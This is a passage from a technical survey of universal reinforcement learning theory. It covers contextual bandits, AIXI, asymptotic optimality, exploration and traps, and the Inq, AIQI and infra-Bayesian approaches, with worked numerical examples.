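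Hutter proved a parallel result for individual classes of active environments in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If a countable class has any self-optimizing policy, then planning with a mixture over the class also gives one. The result does not establish which classes have such a policy.

*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) extends optimistic learning to a learner that acts. At each step, the learner sees a context (such as a patient's record), chooses an action, and sees only that action's reward. Each pair of context and action has fixed reward probabilities. The learner succeeds if, in the long run, its average reward is at least as high as that of every fixed rule for choosing actions based on contexts.

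With finitely many actions and bounded rewards, learning is possible exactly when the contexts meet one condition. However the possible contexts are divided into a sequence of separate groups, the number of groups visited in the first T steps must grow more slowly than T. All stationary processes and many others meet this condition. One learning rule works for all of them, combining a general policy for contexts that rarely recur with a separate bandit learner for each context that recurs often. The condition is the same for a learner that sees the correct answer every time, so seeing only the reward of the chosen action doesn't shrink the set of learnable processes.

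However, Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) prove in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* that no optimistically universal rule exists when the rewards can vary over time, there are finitely many actions (at least two), and the contexts can take a continuous range of values. This is because the two strategies conflict. In their construction, one action is safe, another is uncertain, and the contexts repeat. A learner that generalizes has to explore the uncertain action less and less, but that action may be the better one for a particular repeated context.

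The second paper also allows rewards that depend on all the learner's past actions, and gives an exact condition for when learning is then possible. The learner needs to know in advance how fast it may treat repeated contexts as new ones. If the learner only has to come within a fixed margin of the benchmark, the original condition on the contexts is enough, and one rule works for all contexts that meet it.

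This theory's benchmark leaves out the lasting effects of actions. The learner's actions never influence the contexts, and Blanchard and colleagues compare each reward with what another action would have earned at that moment, after the same history. This is the usual regret that Arora and colleagues criticized. Behind the wrong door, every action earns 0, so the learner incurs no regret after the first step.

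More recent work leaves the same gap. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) studies which restricted sets of functions allow optimistic learning, but only for prediction. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* lets decisions change future data, but it builds on a theory that assumes uniform concentration, which roughly means that past losses are a reliable guide to future losses for all candidate rules at once. The new version can keep this assumption, although the future data now depend on the learner. The two-door example violates it, because the rewards behind one door are no guide to those behind the other.

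## What convergence guarantees do universal agents have?

The broadest class of environments that theorists usually consider contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including those with traps. The ideal learner for this class is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 by extending Solomonoff's mixture to a learner that acts. AIXI is by definition optimal on average over its prior, but this does not imply that its actions ever become as good as they could be.

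### AIXI

The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is

V(π, ν, h) = the expected value of (1 − γ)(r + γr′ + γ²r″ + …)

where r, r′, r″ and so on are the rewards that follow h, and γ is the discount factor. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are. Now let ξ be the mixture over all computable environments, with prior weight 2^(−K(ν)) for each ν, and let w(ν | h) be the weight of ν after history h. The value of π under the mixture is

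V(π, ξ, h) = the sum over ν of w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h)

AIXI is the policy that maximizes this sum. Finding its next action requires considering every possible action, every observation and reward that could follow, the best action after each of those, and so on into the future. Hutter's original formula works the same way, but adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed lifetime.

No policy has a higher expected reward under these weights. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, this makes AIXI optimal on average over environments but not in each one. Suppose option A always pays 0.5. Option B always pays 1 in one environment and always pays 0 in another, and the learner gives the environment where B pays a weight of 0.05. With γ = 0.9, trying B once and then keeping to the better option has a value of

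0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4775

Always taking A has a value of 0.5, so the optimal learner never tries B. If B is in fact better, the learner forgoes 0.5 reward per step forever. It would try B if its weight on that possibility were above 1/11, or above 1/101 with γ = 0.99. A higher γ lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it.

### Three standards of success

In a variant of the two-door problem, the learner still has a choice to make behind the good door, where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. Every reward behind the bad door is still 0.

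No policy is self-optimizing here, because none can be sure of reaching 0.5, the best long-run average available from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards that compare the learner, after each history, with the best policy from that point on. Let V*(h) be the highest value any policy can still achieve after history h, and let the gap be V*(h) minus the learner's own value. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to tend to zero, while weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over time.

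| What the learner does | Reaches the best average from the start | Gap tends to zero | Average gap tends to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the bad door | no | yes | yes |
| Opens the good door and always plays "up" | yes | yes | yes |
| Opens the good door and plays "up", except for ever longer runs of "down" from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on | yes | no | yes |

Behind the bad door V*(h) is zero, so the learner's gap is zero too. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that both standards would count a learner as optimal even after it had led itself into an inescapable "hell", and they think this is probably unavoidable when environments can contain traps. In the last row, a run of ten downs lowers the value at the start of the run to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17. Such runs keep occurring, though in a shrinking share of the steps.

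For discounted rewards, "self-optimizing" has a different meaning, which requires the gap to tend to zero even on histories that another policy produced.

### What no policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, provided the discounting is computable. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, with γ = 0.9, a policy's value is at most 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36 whenever it begins a run of three downs. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can begin such a run only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays "down" three times in a row.

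Now change the environment so that, after step T, the third "down" in a row pays 1 and so does every later "down". The policy never encounters this change, so it gets the same rewards as before, makes the same choices, and has a value of at most 0.5. It therefore fails in the changed environment, because a learner that switched to "down" for good would have a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

This argument can fail for a policy that chooses at random. Suppose the policy plays "down" at step t with probability 1/∛t, regardless of its earlier actions. The loss from these experiments tends to zero, but three downs in a row still occur infinitely often, because the chance of such a run at step t is about 1/t and these chances add up to infinity. The search is slow, however. If the reward becomes available at step 1,000,000, the learner has only about an even chance of finding it by step 2,000,000.

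No computable policy, deterministic or random, is strongly optimal in all computable environments. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy would choose. The policy always gets 0, so it fails even the weak standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple modification extends this argument to computable random policies for the strong standard.

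A learner can also fail because it looks too far ahead. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight falls on rewards after step 2t, so the learner looks further ahead as time passes. Suppose also that "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0.25, except that "down" might give 1 after an unbroken run of downs from some step t to step 2t. A learner that keeps testing this possibility lowers its average value by at least 1/64 each time, and one that stops testing may never find the higher reward. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal with this discounting.

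### How a Bayesian learner gets stuck

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau disproved this in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The main idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

For example, suppose option A pays 0.5 as before. The prior gives weight 1/2 to option B never paying and, for each n ≥ 1, weight 2^(−n−1) to B paying 1 from its n-th use onwards. After m failures, the probability that B will ever pay is 1/(2ᵐ + 1). After four failures this is 1/17, below the threshold of 1/11, so the optimal learner permanently stops using B. If B would have paid from its tenth use, the learner never finds out, though stopping was still the right decision on average under its prior.

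Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad prior can prevent exploration altogether, a problem that Meulemans and colleagues also discuss. Suppose doing nothing pays 0.5 per step. The learner gives weight 0.9 to an environment where any other action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and weight 0.1 to the true environment, where any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The learner does nothing, because it expects at most 0.1 per step from acting. Both environments give the same rewards while it does nothing, so the weights never change.

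Solomonoff's weights allow such a prior because they depend on the choice of programming language, and in some languages the threatening environment has a very short program. In a passive environment, a forecaster that gave the truth a weight of only 0.1 would lose at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in total, but the acting learner with the same weight loses half of the available reward at every step. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter ranked finding a natural universal machine as the hardest and the second most important.

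### Policies that do converge

Hutter's theorem from 2002, that planning with a mixture is self-optimizing if any policy is, has a short proof for discounted rewards. Let σ be a self-optimizing policy and π the mixture's optimal policy. Because π maximizes the weighted sum of values,

Σ w(ν | h) [V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h)] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) [V*(ν, h) − V(σ, ν, h)]

where V*(ν, h) is the best value still attainable in ν. The right side tends to zero because σ is self-optimizing. No term on the left is negative, and the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1. The gap of π in the true environment must therefore tend to zero.

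The histories h in this argument come from π, so the gap of σ has to vanish even on histories that σ did not produce. This is why the discounted definition includes other policies' histories. Since AIXI is not self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, the theorem also implies that no policy is self-optimizing there.

An agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality with ordinary discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy for deterministic environments acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of log t random actions. By step 1,000,000 it has explored for only about 95 steps on average. If its current hypothesis leads to bad decisions often enough, some burst will eventually follow the truly optimal policy by chance for long enough to refute the hypothesis.

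This can take an extremely long time. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a target of 0.2 for the average gap, the proof relies on a burst in which 30 random actions all match the optimal ones. The probability of this is about one in a billion, and the number of bursts grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Thompson sampling explores by regularly drawing a new hypothesis to act on, so it needs no separate bursts of exploration. In the example where B has a 0.05 chance of being rewarding, the learner tries B in about one draw in 20 and soon learns the truth. According to Cohen and colleagues, Leike and others proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

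Cohen and colleagues themselves gave the first policy that meets the strong standard in this class. Their learner, Inq, measures how much it expects an experiment to teach it. The information gain from a stretch of experience is

IG = the sum over ν of (new weight of ν) × log [(new weight of ν)/(old weight of ν)]

For each length m, Inq finds the m-step plan, or expedition, with the highest expected information gain. It takes the next action of this plan with probability

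the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

where η is a constant. Inq also considers continuing each expedition that it could have begun in the last few steps. The limits 1/(m²(m + 1)), added over all lengths and starting points, come to exactly 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total. Otherwise Inq acts optimally according to its mixture.

In the example with B, one try settles the question, and the expected information gain is about 0.2 in natural logarithms. With η = 1, Inq chooses the one-step expedition with probability 0.2. After that try it has nothing left to learn, so it stops exploring.

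The proof extends accurate forecasts from the learner's own behaviour to everything it could do. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite. Inq ensures finite entropy by giving complex environments prior weights slightly smaller than 2^(−K(ν)). The probability of each expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does its expected information gain, because the two are proportional. Even the most informative experiment of any fixed length then yields almost no information, so the mixture already predicts the results of every course of action of that length. The action it recommends is then nearly optimal.

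Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. If it committed in advance, its value would keep dropping at the start of long expeditions, as in the last row of the table. But deciding at every step makes long expeditions extremely rare. The probability that the random choices complete a given ten-step expedition is less than one in 10³⁰.

The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class and the learner's horizon to stay bounded. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no policy can meet the strong standard with an unbounded horizon, but they have no proof. In their experiments, a simplified Inq searched grids for a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, another exploring learner. On a 20 × 20 grid, it beat Thompson sampling and matched BayesExp. Thompson sampling probably did worse there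 because it often drew an environment whose dispenser was too far away for its six-step planning, and then moved at random.

### Exploration and traps

An agent that is optimal in the limit in every computable environment has to take fatal risks. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) develops this objection to asymptotic optimality. To see why, suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, and pressing a button ends all reward forever. A second computable environment is identical except that pressing the button gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent cannot distinguish the two before pressing. If it had a positive probability of never pressing, it would have the same probability of missing the higher reward in the second environment, and so would not be asymptotically optimal there. It must therefore press the button with probability 1 in both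 environments.

This applies to the weak standard as well as the strong one. After the button has ended all reward, even the best policy earns nothing, so the learner's gap is zero. AIXI might never press the button, because it weighs the danger against the possible benefit, but for the same reason it may miss the reward in environments where the button is harmless. Unlimited computing power would not resolve this conflict, because the learner has no evidence about the button until it has pressed it.

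### AIQI

AIXI and Inq learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Kim and Lee's learner, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), applies universal prediction directly to its own future rewards. The quantity it predicts is the return,

(1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ᴴ₋₁)

rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. For each action, a Bayesian mixture predicts the return from the history. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, and with probability τ it picks an action at random.

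The learner has to wait H steps to observe all the rewards that make up a return. But a Bayesian mixture needs the result of one prediction before it can make the next. AIQI therefore rotates among N separate mixtures, with N at least H, so that each mixture's last return is complete by the time it has to predict again.

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, suitable settings bring AIQI within ε of the optimum and keep it there, with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the settings τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104 are enough. AIQI then also comes within ε of the optimum under a mixture of the environments, the criterion by which AIXI is optimal.

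The proof begins with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that the forecasts become accurate for the learner's actual behaviour. Constant exploration extends this accuracy to short detours from that behaviour. Every sequence of k actions has a probability of at least (τ/number of actions)^k, so a serious error about a short detour would show up as an error in the forecasts for actual behaviour. AIQI's forecasts therefore eventually identify, at each step of such a detour, which single action would improve its return, and AIQI takes that action unless it is exploring. If no single change would help much at any step, the whole policy is nearly optimal, because rewards beyond the detour have little weight.

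In the example with ε = 0.1 and two actions, the detours last up to 39 steps. The argument then applies only once the forecasts for actual behaviour are accurate to about 10⁻¹²⁹, and the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Constant exploration is also dangerous. If one of the two actions is fatal, this learner takes it within 2,000 steps on average.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimizing for discounted rewards. Suppose each round of a game has two moves. Playing 1 twice gives a reward of 1, playing 1 and then something else gives 0, and starting with any other move gives 0.3. AIQI sees a long record of a careless player who, after starting with 1, plays 1 again only 15% of the time. Starting with 1 earns this player 0.15 on average, so AIQI learns to start with another move, because it judges each action by how well the careless player does afterward rather than by how well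 it could do itself. A learner that models the environment would work out the rules from the same record and play 1 twice. Kim and Lee use a general version of this game to prove that AIQI can miss the optimum by more than ε on histories generated by another policy.

They also tested a computable version that uses context-tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, a three-card poker game and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. Given the same computing time, the new learner did better on all three because it doesn't simulate possible futures before each move. MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments do not test the theorem, because their settings were far from what it requires. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, H and N were both 4, but the proof needs N to be larger than H.

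### Grain of truth and reflective oracles

AIQI's theorem requires the mixture to include the true distribution of the learner's returns. This is the grain-of-truth condition applied to returns, and it is hard to meet because that distribution depends on the learner's policy, which depends on the mixture. The same difficulty arises when two learners interact. If two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, but AIXI is incomputable, so neither is on the other's list of computable environments. In 2009 Hutter thought that a satisfactory solution to this problem should be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award.

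Reflective oracles are the main solution so far. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither fixed answer is correct. But if the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the definition allows any answer when the probability equals the threshold. Randomization helps for the same reason it did with the drivers who react to a forecast at a cutoff.

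Kim and Lee let AIQI's mixture include every return-predictor that a program with access to such an oracle can estimate. AIQI can be such a program if it is allowed to break ties between actions at random, so the mixture includes the correct predictor of its own returns. If several AIQI learners interact and each meets the condition, their policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no learner can gain more than ε by changing its policy.

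Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns one model of the environment and another of itself. It estimates the value of each action by simulating its own future behaviour, rather than searching through all possible plans as AIXI does, and takes the action with the highest value. The original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They show that adding constant random exploration brings Self-AIXI within any chosen margin of the optimum, if the true environment and the learner's own policy are both in its classes of models.

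Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation between the learner and its environment. Their agents assign weights to "universes", each describing the agent and everything around it. With reflective oracles, the class can include every computable universe and still meet the grain-of-truth condition. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with the same number of unrelated agents, so an agent whose prior favours simplicity expects others to resemble it.

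These embedded agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium (the paper's term), in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since the learner that never tries option B also responds optimally to its beliefs and forecasts its own future correctly.

### What remains open

For a passive learner, a mixture's total expected excess loss is at most log₂(1/w). Finding a comparable bound for a learner that acts is an open problem. The bound would have to limit the total reward the learner loses, cover a similarly broad class of environments, and apply to a method that a computer can run. Ideally, it would still be useful if the true environment were not in the class.

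Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure lost reward against. A benchmark fixed at the start is unattainable if there are traps, while one based only on what is still attainable doesn't count the damage already done. Hutter considered the meaning of universal optimality the most important and probably the hardest of his questions about AIXI's optimality. He suggested starting with limited classes of environments, or proving relative results like his 2002 theorem. He also suggested competing with a given set of policies in any environment, but doubted that this would work for learners that act.

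Some rates are known for finite classes, but the bound of Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag grows in proportion to the number of environments, while the bound for passive prediction grows only with its logarithm. The hidden 20-bit code example shows that this difference is sometimes unavoidable. A guarantee as strong as the passive one therefore requires further conditions on the class, and nobody has identified the right ones.

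Computability also requires a smaller class. Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a source of random numbers can run their weakly optimal policy if another program can list the environments in the class. A program can list, for example, the finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. Inq is computable for finite classes. Neither result gives a way to handle a realistically large class in a reasonable amount of time.

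Ryabko conjectures that all problems of inference, including reinforcement learning, might be reducible to prediction, exploration and hypothesis testing. Inq partly fits this pattern, since it combines a mixture predictor with a separate exploration rule. But the conjecture does not specify how to combine the parts, or which guarantees would still hold once they are combined.

### When the truth is not in the class

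Even passive prediction is difficult when the class of predictors does not include the true source. Ryabko proves that for some classes, some forecaster does nearly as well as the best predictor in the class on any data, but every Bayesian mixture over the class has an average loss that stays higher by a fixed amount. He concludes that it is better to enlarge the class until it includes the true source, even if the best achievable error is then above zero.

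A learner can sometimes predict well even when its model class doesn't contain the true source, provided the class is broad enough. In 2009 Hutter asked about a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are incomputable. No computable source produces this sequence, but its even bits are easy to predict. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalized version of Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict them. They left open what happens if the regularity is only probabilistic.

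For learners that act, good performance within the class guarantees very little outside it. Suppose the class contains only bandits, where each use of an action gives an independent observation with fixed probabilities. A policy could take the worse of two actions while its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switch permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. In any bandit, the probability that the pattern lasts for 40 steps is less than one in a trillion, so the policy's expected loss is small throughout the class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, the policy takes the worse action forever.

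Vanessa Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism to provide guarantees in such cases. Its hypotheses, called laws, describe some regularities and leave everything else open. For each situation and action, a law gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The learner judges a policy by its worst-case expected loss under the law. A class of laws is learnable if, as the learner becomes more patient, one family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best worst-case result for every law in the class.

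Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and one law says that every even bit is 1 but leaves the odd bits open. In the worst case every guess about an odd bit is wrong, so the best guaranteed average reward is 0.5. A learner whose class includes this law can achieve that average whatever the odd bits are, even if they are uncomputable. Classes of laws that are the counterparts of bandits are always learnable. So are the counterparts of POMDPs with finitely many hidden states, if the learner can get from any state to any other however the things the law leaves open turn out.

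But these guarantees are weak when outcomes are better than the worst case. If the learner guessed 80% of the odd bits correctly by luck, it could get half of the even bits wrong and still average 0.65, well above the 0.5 that the law guarantees. A richer class, with laws that explain more of this luck, would rule out some of this behaviour, but it is unclear how rich the class would have to be. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps either. The two-door environments are laws that leave nothing unspecified, so any class that contains both is unlearnable.
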